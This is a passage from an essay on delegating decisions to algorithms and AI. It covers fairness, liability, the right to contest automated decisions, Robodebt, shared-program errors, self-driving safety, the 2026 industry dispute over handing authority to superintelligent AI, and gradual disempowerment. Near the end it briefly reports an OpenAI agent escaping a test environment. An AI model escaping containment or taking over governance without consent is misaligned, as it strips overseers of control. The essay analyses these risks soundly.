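| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Get a high score | 500 | 200 |
| Get a high score and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Get a high score but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 40% | 10% |

Among people who will not go on to offend, those in Group A are four times as likely to get a high score as those in the other group. A city could equalise the rates in the last row by using a different threshold for each group, but then a high score would mean different things for different people. A more accurate program would reduce this conflict, but only perfect prediction would end it. The choice depends on what a justice system owes defendants, so a legislature should make it openly. The legislature could still let a program apply that choice to each case.

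### Who answers for the decision?

When a program does harm, it may be unclear whom to blame. Andreas Matthias described this problem in his 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap*. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, and its users cannot fully control it, so blaming either can seem unfair.

The law can make an organisation pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault, as it often does for defective products. If a hospital were automatically liable for its program's errors, injured patients might get compensation more easily than now, when they usually have to prove that a doctor was negligent. Courts can also reject an organisation's claim that its software is responsible instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible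 for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

Money is only part of what people want from accountability. Someone sent to prison may want to face a person who heard the case, could have decided otherwise, and might lose their job for deciding badly. This is a much better argument for human judges than for human prescribers, since most patients care more about avoiding a stroke than about having a person to hold responsible. The argument also holds only if that person makes the decision rather than signing whatever the program produces.

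People also need a way to contest a decision. As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so a bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass the score on.

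The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people might gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than from a right to a human one. If a program wrongly refuses a loan, a second program might be more likely than a tired employee to correct the error. But an applicant can raise something the rule doesn't account for, and the appeal can then reveal that the rule itself is wrong. A second program built on the same rule would probably repeat the mistake. Appeals to a person or a program help only those who notice an error and have the time to fight it.

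### One error in a million cases

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when many people receive the same wrong decision. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid welfare by dividing people's yearly earnings evenly across the year. Someone who lived on benefits for six months and then earned A$26,000 in the next six would be treated as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while unemployed. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies individually, but now the government left people to find old payslips and prove otherwise. By the time the scheme ended, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

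Robodebt's main error was simple averaging, which did not need AI. Errors can be harder to find in a system that learns, and many organisations may buy the same system. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a good borrower is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same program, one good borrower in ten can't get a loan from any of them.

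Sharing a program can also hurt the organisations that use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that several firms can hire worse people overall when they all switch to the same, more accurate ranking. Each firm gains from a better ranking, but together they lose the benefit of independent opinions, which let one firm spot a good candidate whom another missed.

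For medical errors, the average might still favour one program. Suppose a country makes a million blood-thinner decisions a year. Doctors would get 60,000 wrong. The program normally gets 10,000 wrong, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes it wrong in half of all cases. The expected number of errors is

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 500,000 = 14,900

This is far below the doctors' total, although a bad year could overwhelm the hospitals. If hospitals used five equally good programs that failed independently, each for a fifth of the patients, the average would stay the same, but a year in which one failed would have about 108,000 errors instead of 500,000. Hospitals could also try each update on a few patients first. Correcting a shared program once corrects it everywhere, which is impossible with a million separate human decisions. The risk of repeated errors is therefore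 mostly a reason to use varied programs and test them carefully, not to return each case to a doctor.

### What insisting on a person can cost

Keeping people in charge can also cause deaths. In the earlier hospital example, doctors make 60 errors in 1,000 decisions and the program makes 10. If one error in ten causes a stroke or a serious bleed, leaving the decisions to doctors harms five more patients per 1,000. The hospital would need to explain how those patients benefited from having doctors decide.

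Driving is a clearer case. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as described earlier, and few people care deeply about holding the steering wheel. Those who do enjoy driving also put pedestrians at risk. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, used a computer model to compare allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly every scenario, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The model could not determine how the public would react to early crashes, and a backlash might delay the technology for years.

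The case for delegation is strongest when people agree on the goal and a worse human decision would harm others. Supporters of much broader delegation begin their argument with cases like driving.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued about how far this reasoning extends. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees agreed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view said that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Similarly, if AI becomes better than anyone at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand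 over control could be irrational or even unethical.

The comparison with self-driving cars works for decisions that resemble driving. The passenger chooses the destination, nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, and a regulator can count the crashes and take the cars off the road. In government, people disagree about which goals to pursue, and if they delegate its decisions to AI, they might also hand over the power to regulate that AI.

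Some people defend handing over that much. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned (that its goals were good). Teslo asks how anyone could establish this, and when most of humanity would have consented. She also describes an AI developer who expects such a handover and told her it was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. His argument doesn't need premise 5, since he may think people would lose a great deal and still see no better option.

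Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding the view that Axios had associated with him. Castro reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, he argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. This is close to Estlund's position, because an autocrat who rules efficiently still lacks the right to rule.

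In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Amodei thought more autonomy in such tasks would often be desirable and save many lives. But he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself.

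Axios stood by its report, which included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The report also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei for and against handing decisions to AI. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decided worse, which amounts to rejecting premise 5 for those cases.

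Observers disagreed about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the Axios framing uncharitable and found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

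In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objected that even if the denial is sincere, a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such AI at all, and nobody had held a vote on that. Societies rarely vote on inventions in advance, and elected governments can still restrict them. But Lovely points out that Amodei expects joint oversight by democratic governments to take years to arrange, yet has written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the decision to build it would be made before that oversight existed.

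Leaders of rival companies called for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The three men's public positions on whether AI should govern were close, but none of them explained in these exchanges how to tell when the tasks given to AI add up to governing.

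Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had addressed part of this problem a week before the Axios report in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay he adapted from a lecture at Harvard. He said the essay gave his own views. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he describes a widespread belief in the industry that machines will replace people in running companies and governments. He said people hold this belief because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He rejected the belief and argued that its supporters had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people, since they would have predicted much higher unemployment by now. But he conceded that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

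On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits.

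OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

(p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A limit on perplexity would restrict how capable a model can be, but not how many decisions people give it. A country could hand its welfare system, courts and budget to a model much less capable than the limit allows.

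### Can small delegations add up to government?

Suppose a city lets one program sort residents' complaints, another choose where the police patrol, and a third draft the budget. Officials can justify each of these choices on its own. But after ten years, the mayor may mostly approve plans that programs wrote for problems that other programs selected, even though nobody decided that AI should govern the city. Altman similarly said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

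*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, sets out the fullest version of this worry. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over these roles, people lose this leverage, even if they keep the vote and no AI rebels. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble an oil state, with little need to please its citizens. These effects can reinforce one another, because companies with fewer workers to answer to could spend more on lobbying for rules that favour automation.

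Competition makes it hard for one organisation to keep people in charge of decisions. Suppose two hospital chains each decide whether to keep doctors in charge of prescribing. The table gives the yearly profit of one chain, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps doctors in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doctors in charge | 10 | 4 |
| Delegates | 12 | 8 |

Each chain earns more by delegating, whatever its rival does, so both delegate and earn 8, although both would have earned 10 if neither had. This result assumes that everyone is worse off when everyone delegates, perhaps because no chain has skilled doctors left when a program fails. If both would earn 11 by delegating, competition would speed up an improvement.

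The industry's experience gives this argument some support. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents got out of a test environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is one reason it wants rules that bind every company. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals. Apart from not building superintelligence, Mowshowitz himself knows of no plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one.

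One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people could keep their influence by owning the machines, much as many retired people live comfortably without working. But pensioners depend on courts and governments to protect their savings, and those institutions still need other people. Ownership is also very unequal, so this would protect shareholders more than everyone else.

A more promising reply is that trustworthy AI would help people notice the problem and organise against it. A faithful adviser could explain the budget to a voter and warn that a proposed law would weaken elections. But even if both hospital chains in the table had excellent advisers, each would still learn that it gains by delegating. To prevent this, the advisers would have to help people agree on binding rules, and those who profit from delegation would have advisers too.

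Ball's point about unemployment is another reply. If people have kept their jobs despite AI that would have astonished forecasters ten years ago, they may also keep more of their influence than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But this is weak evidence about later systems, because people could keep their jobs while the share of decisions they actually make falls.

Each delegation can therefore hand over only a task, while all of them together hand over government. One way to detect this is to ask whether people could take the decisions back. A single hospital could test this by having its doctors prescribe without the program for a week. If every hospital in a country had stopped training doctors to prescribe, the country could pass a law ending the delegation, but nobody would be ready to take over, and voters might reasonably refuse to accept the resulting deaths.
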